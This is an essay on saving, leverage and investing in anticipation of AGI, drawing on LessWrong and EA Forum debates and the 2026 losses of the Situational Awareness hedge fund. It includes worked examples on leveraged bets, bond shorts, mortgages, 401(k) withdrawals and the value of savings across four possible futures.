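Even without a crash, too much leverage can turn a good bet into a losing one, as a commenter pointed out in Dai's thread. Suppose a share has equal chances each year of rising 50% and falling 30%. One good year and one bad year turn $100 into $105. An investor with twice the exposure would gain 100% and lose 60% in the same two years, turning $100 into $80. The leveraged bet has a higher average return, but only because a few lucky people make enormous gains. Most people who repeat it many times end up with almost nothing. Under the Kelly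 criterion, a formula for the bet size that makes money grow fastest in the long run, an investor would put only two-thirds of their money into this share and borrow nothing.

Some readers of the dialogue suggested funds that deliver three times the daily return of chip or tech shares. Their owners never owe a broker money, but they lose money when prices fluctuate and end up where they started. If an index falls 10% one day and recovers completely the next, a triple fund is still down almost 7%.

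### Betting against bonds, and owing money at a fixed rate

The dialogue also covered shorting long-term bonds, to profit if AGI raises interest rates. A short seller borrows a bond, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. A 30-year bond that pays 4% loses about 15% of its value if rates rise to 5%, and about 57% if they rise to 10%. The short seller can never gain more than the bond's price, so without leverage this trade cannot double their money.

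Holding a short position in bonds while waiting for rates to rise is expensive, because the short seller pays the interest on the bond and usually earns less on cash. One commenter put the average cost at 2% a year since 1977, then found a paper with an estimate nearer 0.5%. The commenter also noted that futures allow a $100,000 short position with about $7,400 of collateral, which makes it easy to take on far too much leverage. Kreutter favoured the trade, while Eden would have waited until an AI take-off was visibly under way. Mowshowitz worried that someone who bet too early would have no money left when rates finally rose.

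A borrower with a fixed-rate mortgage profits from the same rise in rates without most of these dangers, because their own rate stays the same. Someone who had fixed a $300,000 mortgage at 2.5% would owe about $7,500 a year in interest, while the same sum in short-term government debt at 5% would earn $15,000. The lender doesn't normally ask for more collateral when house prices fall. Kreutter and Mowshowitz both recommended this kind of debt, and Mowshowitz called his own mortgage a good trade that AI had made better. But the borrower still has to make the payments, and may be unable to if they lose their income to AI.

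Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, advised against nearly all other debt taken on in expectation of doom. He argued that people who intend to repay a loan due in 2033 must start preparing now, so the loan adds little to what they can spend. Those who don't intend to repay it will be in serious trouble if the world is still there in 2033.

Mowshowitz argued that even Eliezer Yudkowsky's views would not justify much borrowing. Yudkowsky has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone, and in Mowshowitz's summary he thinks AGI could come very soon and seems inevitable by 2050 unless civilisation collapses. That leaves a large chance that the loan will come due before AGI arrives. Borrowing might make sense for someone who was far more certain about the date and had a very good use for the money, but Mowshowitz did not think that much certainty was warranted. People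 can reasonably worry about AI, or spend their careers on it, with much less certainty.

### Whether worriers should bet on a crash

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why people who fear an AI catastrophe are not shorting the stock market. He argued that if they are right, the bet would be a hedge rather than a gamble. He dismissed common answers such as "I don't know when the world is going to end" and "what do I need money for?"

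A reply on the EA Forum argued that those answers were better than Cowen allowed. If AI kills everyone quickly, nobody collects on the bet. If AI companies make huge profits while the world becomes more dangerous, share prices rise, and short sellers can lose many times what they put in. Shorting helps only when AI does damage slowly enough for the market to fall while money is still useful. The reply accepted the case for some kind of hedge because this scenario seemed possible, but it found no good one.

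The author wanted protection against a 10% chance of something terrible at an unknown time between 4 and 20 years away. Put options, which gain when prices fall, are very expensive over such a long period. Funds that track expected market volatility lose money steadily in the meantime, and one had lost 90% of its value in about five years. Even the Covid crash only returned its price to its level of about three and a half years earlier. A commenter still thought betting on volatility was probably the best trade, since AI could make the world strange without anyone knowing which way prices would go.

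Cowen's challenge does apply to people who would need money after a crash. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned on the EA Forum in 2024 that AI safety organisations were in that position. Some of their largest donors held stakes in Meta or Anthropic, and AI shares would probably fall at the same time as crypto and the rest of the market. Donors' capital might halve just as the public concluded that AI safety advocates had been alarmists.

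Todd estimated that Nvidia's option prices implied about a 15% chance that its shares would halve within a year. He still had about half of his own share exposure in AI companies, because he thought the market underestimated AI's long-run effects. He also took some comfort in the fact that a crash would probably mean slower AI progress and so less danger. But a commenter argued that if a crash gives safety work more time, donors should hold assets that rise when AI shares fall, so that they have money to fund that work then.

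### The Situational Awareness fund

AI shares fell sharply in July 2026, and a hedge fund built on the expectation of AGI nearly collapsed. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a former OpenAI researcher who became famous in 2024 for *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting very rapid AI progress. He started the fund that year and gave it the same name. He had no trading experience, and the fund had eight employees when its assets peaked at $45 billion, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

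The fund's reported returns imply that it gained about 439% in the first half of 2026. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argued that this number alone should have worried people, and that the size, timing and leverage of a trade matter more than being right. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. An investor who borrows three dollars for each of their own loses everything if the investments fall 25%. Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, which had been among the fund's largest holdings in the spring, each fell more than 35% in July, according to Ynetnews' *AI boom bet unravels*.

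Banks then demanded more collateral for the fund's margin loans, so Aschenbrenner sold shares, which pushed their prices down and led to further demands. This cycle makes margin loans dangerous. Rival traders had worked out what he owned and bet that he would have to sell. He tried to raise cash by selling $3.5 billion of the fund's stake in Anthropic, but the deal fell through. Ken Griffin's investment firm, Citadel, then bought most of the fund's public shares at more than 10% below the market price, and Aschenbrenner repaid the lenders.

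The fund lost 67% in July. In a letter to investors that Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters, Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run and wrote that the fund had removed all its leverage. The fund was still up 80% for the year, and by the end of September it was up 88.5% after fees, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Anyone who joined at the start of July, however, had lost about 65% by the end of September and needed a gain of 186% to break even.

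AI shares fell again in October, after the period those figures cover. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026) reported that the fund owned more than $440 million of the cloud company SharonAI at the end of September. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. If the fund kept them all, it lost about $255 million, or less than 3% of its roughly $10 billion. It also owned call options on other AI companies, including Nebius, which fell 35%. The filing does not show whether the fund kept any of these positions.

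Aschenbrenner has since talked to Wall Street banks about borrowing again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). His views on AI have not become more cautious. Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (2026) reports that in his latest investor letter he forecast "full-on superintelligence in 2028", backed Anthropic and predicted that Nvidia would lose its advantage over competitors.

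LessWrong readers disagreed about whether the fund had failed. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not surprised by what Aschenbrenner went on to do. He recalled that when they first met, Aschenbrenner had scorned him for not deferring to the smart people who expected AGI later. Yudkowsky described him as someone who preaches modesty but does not notice when his own ideas contradict it. Another commenter, unnamed in the archived copy, pointed out that the fund was still up about 80% for the year after great returns earlier, so its investors had not necessarily been irrational. Someone who appears to be Habryka, since the reply links to his X account, argued that the fund had lost nearly everything it had not put into Anthropic. If Anthropic had been 25% of the fund and had gained 620%, and everything else had gone to zero, the fund would be up 80%.

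The arithmetic is correct, but many other combinations also give 80%. In November the Financial Times estimated that the Anthropic stake was worth $5 billion, about half of what the fund had left, so some of the fund's other assets seem to have survived. The reply's broader point is better supported. Anthropic was still private in July, so ordinary investors could not have bought the stake that helped the fund recover. They could have copied the fund's public holdings, which it had to sell at a discount because it had borrowed to buy them.

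## Saving, spending and what money is worth after AGI

In the 2023 dialogue *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that investors should favour assets that pay off in futures where wealth matters, and worry less about other futures. Savings would be useless to an investor who died, could be wiped out by a revolution or a confiscatory tax, and might be unnecessary in a utopia. But they would matter if AGI left people without capital behind, or gave great influence to those who had money at the right moment.

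Another participant described this as assuming that things will get weird, but not too weird. Will Eden thought a few per cent of a portfolio was worth spending on cruder protection, such as stored food and hidden gold coins. The others doubted that buried gold would help much in an upheaval caused by AI.

### Four futures

The forums' arguments mostly concern four futures. In the first, AGI does not arrive before retirement, and savings pay for retirement as usual. In the second, AI takes over most paid work and property law survives, but governments do little for people who have lost their wages. In the third, everyone shares in the wealth AI creates. In the fourth, AI kills everyone, or somebody seizes what savers own.

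An asset's value today is a sum over these futures. Each future adds its probability, multiplied by how much the asset grows in that future and by how much an extra dollar is worth then compared with a dollar spent now. The example below uses invented numbers for someone who holds AI shares.

| Future | Probability | Shares multiply by | Worth of an extra dollar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI before retirement | 40% | 0.7 | 1 | 0.28 |
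| AGI, property intact, little public support | 20% | 10 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Shared abundance | 25% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Extinction or expropriation | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100% | | | **about 6.4** |

A dollar put into AI shares is worth about 6.4 times a dollar spent today, even though the shares lose money in the most likely future. Of that 6.4, 6 comes from a future with a one-in-five chance of happening. Under the same assumptions, a dollar held as cash that only keeps up with inflation is worth 1.01 times a dollar spent today, so whether saving makes sense depends heavily on what the saver buys.

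The total depends heavily on the probability of the second future. If that probability falls to 2% and the other 18 percentage points go to shared abundance, the total drops to 1.1. If the second future is impossible, the total is 0.5, and the owner should spend the money. The probability of the fourth future, extinction, matters much less. Raising it to 50% and shrinking the others in proportion still leaves a total of 3.8. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely can therefore have good reason to save, while someone who expects a generous welfare state may have little reason to.

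The 3 in the table suits a person who would otherwise be living on about a third of what they spend today, assuming the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already has. The worker from the earlier example, who could not come close to replacing a salary, might be in that position. But a person with $1 million in AI shares would have $10 million in the second future, so an extra dollar would make almost no difference to them.

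### Would owners keep what they own?

The best-known case for capital mattering after AGI is an essay by the LessWrong user L Rudolf L, who argues that talent is currently hard to buy. Able people are rare and hard to identify, and many of the best care more about their work than about pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. Once an AI system can do the work of a star researcher, anyone who pays for the computing power can run copies of it, so money would buy results far more easily.

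At the same time, people without money would lose their main source of power, their labor. Governments now have a practical reason to keep workers educated and prosperous, because the economy and the army depend on them. Once AI does that work, Rudolf argued, governments would treat people well only out of benevolence. Large reductions in inequality have come from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues, so Rudolf did not expect voters to bring one about, and those who were rich when AGI arrived would stay ahead permanently.

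This supports only part of the second future. Rudolf thought governments might well pay everyone a basic income, and the best case in the essay resembles a richer and more unequal Norway. In that case, an extra dollar could buy power or status, but few people would need it for rent. Rudolf later said the essay was about society losing its dynamism and most people losing their influence. He regretted that readers had taken it as advice to accumulate savings.

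Trammell and Patel (2025) took the idea further in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, arguing that full automation would probably make inequality grow without limit, eventually leaving the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors in control of the galaxies. Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that this conclusion follows from its premises by basic maths, but that the premises are absurd. They require humans to stay in control, keep owning most of the capital and have their property claims respected at any scale. He wrote that if AI systems can own property, the ones instructed to seek the highest returns will end up with all of it.

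He quoted several people who shared his doubts. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared human property claims against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka said that ownership had not survived changes this large in the past. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit called faith in AGI shares the second stage of denial, after faith that one's own labour will always be valuable.

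Mowshowitz was more hopeful about a future in which people keep control. He thought the world would then be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in material comfort, and he expected a democracy to redistribute a great deal. Without redistribution, he wrote, people with no capital would depend on charity or die. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Ho (2026) sorted the main proposals for universal redistribution into a simple taxonomy.

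These arguments count against the second future, which requires both courts that protect small shareholders from far more powerful owners and a government that will not collect a small tax to feed the unemployed. That combination seems unlikely to last for centuries, but it is easier to imagine for a few years if jobs disappear faster than legislatures act. It is also more likely in countries that have no big AI companies to tax, since, as Rudolf noted, even a generous American basic income would probably not cover foreigners. A saver in Manila may reasonably give the second future a higher probability than one in Oslo.

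Owners could also lose out without any violence. The LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* accepted that capital will probably matter more after AGI, but doubted that small holders would keep theirs. It described a scenario in which a few French nobles made the kingdom's laws so complicated and its finances so full of loopholes that the other nobles lost their position by due process. A different reply to Rudolf predicted that "capital" would become a useless category, because once AI makes results easy to buy, value moves to whatever is still scarce. In that case, property rights might survive, but AI shares could still be the wrong thing to own. Either objection lowers the tenfold growth in the table. If growth in the second future is threefold instead, the total falls from 6.4 to about 2.2, which still favours saving.

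### Money before AGI and money after it

Commenters on the dialogue had already disagreed about this. Tamsin Leake thought that wealth would be useless after AGI. Leake argued that whoever builds the AI that takes over will choose its goals, and is unlikely to give people control over the future in proportion to their wealth. On this view, any money still unspent when AGI arrives should have gone towards making it go well. Leake also expected a well-meaning winner to reward those who had helped. Another commenter objected that nobody can check in advance whether the winner would do so.

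Leake's main opponent called it critical to enter the AGI era with wealth or wealthy connections, because nobody will be able to build a fortune by working. The opponent argued that abundance has limits, that somebody has to decide how to use it, and that people with money have always had more say. The opponent admitted that property would not help after something like the Russian revolution of 1917, but saw no reason to bet everything on that outcome. Much of this disagreement is about how AGI arrives. Leake pictured a single AI that takes over at one moment, while the opponent pictured a service that customers pay for, like today's models.

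A long comment on Rudolf's essay made a more careful case against saving. The commenter accepted that money might still exist after AGI but doubted that a person's savings would carry over. There could be a war, or the people in charge could reward loyalty instead of wealth. Even savings that did carry over would do less for their owner. A nice house makes a real difference to someone in a cheap apartment, but a whole planet is hardly better than half of one. A reader replied that money could be an exception if it buys a longer life, because twice as much money could then be worth nearly twice as much, and the commenter agreed.

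The same commenter thought that anyone who wants to influence the future should spend now, while they have less competition. By the commenter's estimate, people are spending perhaps billions of dollars to shape how AGI turns out, but hold something like a hundred trillion that they would still have after it arrives. Another reader replied that most of those people would not be competing for the same things, since less than 3% of income goes to broadly altruistic causes today.

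That reader made a rough estimate. World wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is two-billionths of it, and might buy ten times that share of influence over causes few other people care about. If another $10 billion for AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, $1 million would cut it by 0.0001 percentage points. By this estimate, giving now is roughly 100 times better, though the reader thought other reasonable guesses could reverse the result. The comparison is useful to donors but doesn't apply to money a worker needs for rent.

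### Retirement accounts

In his 2023 advice for people worried about AI, Mowshowitz told them to keep saving most, but not all, of what they otherwise would for retirement. He preferred to call this building up assets, since the money could be useful long before retirement and in futures far from normal. He also argued that people who make no provision for an ordinary future get anxious as it approaches and find it harder to admit a mistake. He thought living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty, though he did suggest having a few important experiences sooner.

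People who expect AGI in ten years may still benefit from American retirement accounts such as the 401(k), because they can withdraw the money early by paying a 10% penalty plus the usual income tax. Mowshowitz estimated that this would take about a week and said that the tax advantages outweigh the penalty after a few years. A commenter on the dialogue was contributing the maximum each year for the same reason. Another warned that accounts with a narrow choice of index funds prevent their owners from betting on AI.

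How long a 401(k) takes to make up for the early withdrawal penalty depends on the tax rates. Suppose a worker who pays 24% income tax can either put $10,000 into a 401(k) or take it as pay and invest the remaining $7,600. If the tax rate is still 24% at an early withdrawal, tax and the 10% penalty take 34%, so the 401(k) starts out worth $6,600, compared with $7,600 outside it. If both investments return 7% a year and the outside return is taxed at 24% every year, the 401(k) catches up in about nine years. It takes longer to catch up with shares held outside it, because their owner pays capital gains tax only on selling. At a 15% capital gains rate and with no dividends, the shares must grow about eightfold before the 401(k) is ahead.

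The penalty matters least for someone who has lost a job to AI, which is the situation the hedge is for. If the worker's lower income means the withdrawal is taxed at 12%, the tax and the 10% penalty together take 22%, less than the 24% saved at the start. The account is then better from the first day, and an employer match would improve it further.

### How much to save

In March 2025, the EA Forum user Denkenberger proposed multiplying the amount you would save in a normal world by the chance that transformative AI (TAI) will *not* arrive before you plan to retire. With the 40% from the table, a person who would normally save $10,000 a year would save $4,000. Denkenberger suggested that effective altruists donate much of the rest.

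The rule works for three of the four futures, since savings are needed if AGI does not come and hardly matter if everyone is rich or dead. But it also treats savings as unimportant in the second future, where people have no wages and a dollar is worth most. Suppose AGI arrives after ten years and every dollar saved in AI shares has grown tenfold. Someone who followed the rule has $400,000 and can spend $16,000 a year at a 4% withdrawal rate. Someone who saved the full amount has $1 million and can spend $40,000. Counting both futures in which savings are needed would raise the rate from 40% to 60% of the full amount, and even that doesn't account for how much more the money matters to a person without wages.

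Denkenberger partly acknowledged this problem. He wrote that people might need to save somewhat more than his rule indicates to stay as confident that they won't run out of money, and he made exceptions for those who expect to lose their jobs soon or have generous employer matching. He also expected savings to grow quickly during TAI while living costs fell. His rule is reasonable for people confident of public support but risky for others.

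In the dialogue, Noah Kreutter applied similar thinking to careers. He argued that a degree or junior post that pays off in fifteen years is a long-dated investment in one's own labour, and that AGI may make that labour worthless. He advised people to earn as much as possible early and to avoid graduate school. Mowshowitz agreed about long plans such as the tenure track, but said he would rather be rich in reputation, connections, family and skills than in shares. One commenter, who had left a very high salary in tech for Oxford about a year earlier, defended the choice because graduate school also brings talented friends, credibility and time for research. They called the pay cut obscene, though, and thought they might yet regret the choice.

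### Taking the trip now

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026), a LessWrong post, begins by advising readers to take a trip to Italy now instead of saving the money. As in the debate about interest rates, the reasoning is that people who will soon be either much richer or dead have little reason to save. People in their thirties or younger should therefore usually spend a dollar now instead of keeping it until after 2050, though the author warns against maxing out credit cards.

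This argument covers only the third and fourth futures. The author put the chance of AGI before 2037 above 80%, which is a reason to leave out the first. The second is harder to dismiss. A commenter raised it, advising readers to accumulate capital before their labour becomes worthless. The author answered that most readers do not have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives, and recommended only an emergency fund. The commenter replied that savings too small to last a lifetime still help people live longer, especially outside the United States, and that consumer goods should get cheaper, though land and rent probably will not. The author accepted the point about prices.

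Another commenter wondered whether $1,000 of investments might grow to $1 million by 2040, or to enough by 2050 to buy a fraction of a galaxy, in which case few things on sale today would be worth buying instead. This commenter mainly wanted money for freedom from work, and so valued it highly until investments would cover living costs. The author thought such returns very unlikely on average, because they would require a world unequal enough to shut billions of people out of space forever, but not so unequal that billionaires could dispossess a small investor who had bought Nvidia shares instead of a $7,500 holiday.

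That answer is convincing about buying galaxies but less so about paying rent. If the $7,500 grew tenfold in the second future, it would provide $3,000 a year at a 4% withdrawal rate. That income would matter to someone with no wages, but someone who already had ample savings could take the trip without much worry.

### People who stopped saving

*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, still has the account he opened at Google but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. Soares puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. That belief alone does not justify stopping, because on the invented numbers above, a dollar put into AI shares is worth about three times a dollar spent today even with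 a 60% chance of the fourth future. He would also need to think the second future unlikely, or have a much better use for the money. Not contributing has had a cost so far, since the S&P 500 has more than tripled since the autumn of 2016.

Two nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation made the same choice during the Cold War. Nielsen (2026), in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*, quoted the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in his twenties. Ellsberg and his colleague Alain Enthoven turned down its extremely generous retirement plan because they did not expect to live to collect. Ellsberg died in 2023, aged 92. Mowshowitz, who cited RAND in his advice, thought their view was perhaps not so crazy given how close the world came to nuclear war, but he still thought such a risk should not radically change how most people live.

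In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, posted on 18 November 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong users whether shorter timelines had led them to save less, work less or hurry through their bucket lists. The first two replies argued against these changes. One reader said that people who fear a permanent underclass have a reason to avoid falling into it, and that there is no point rushing through a bucket list unless superintelligence will take one of the opportunities away. The other had become more careful with money, and argued that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%.
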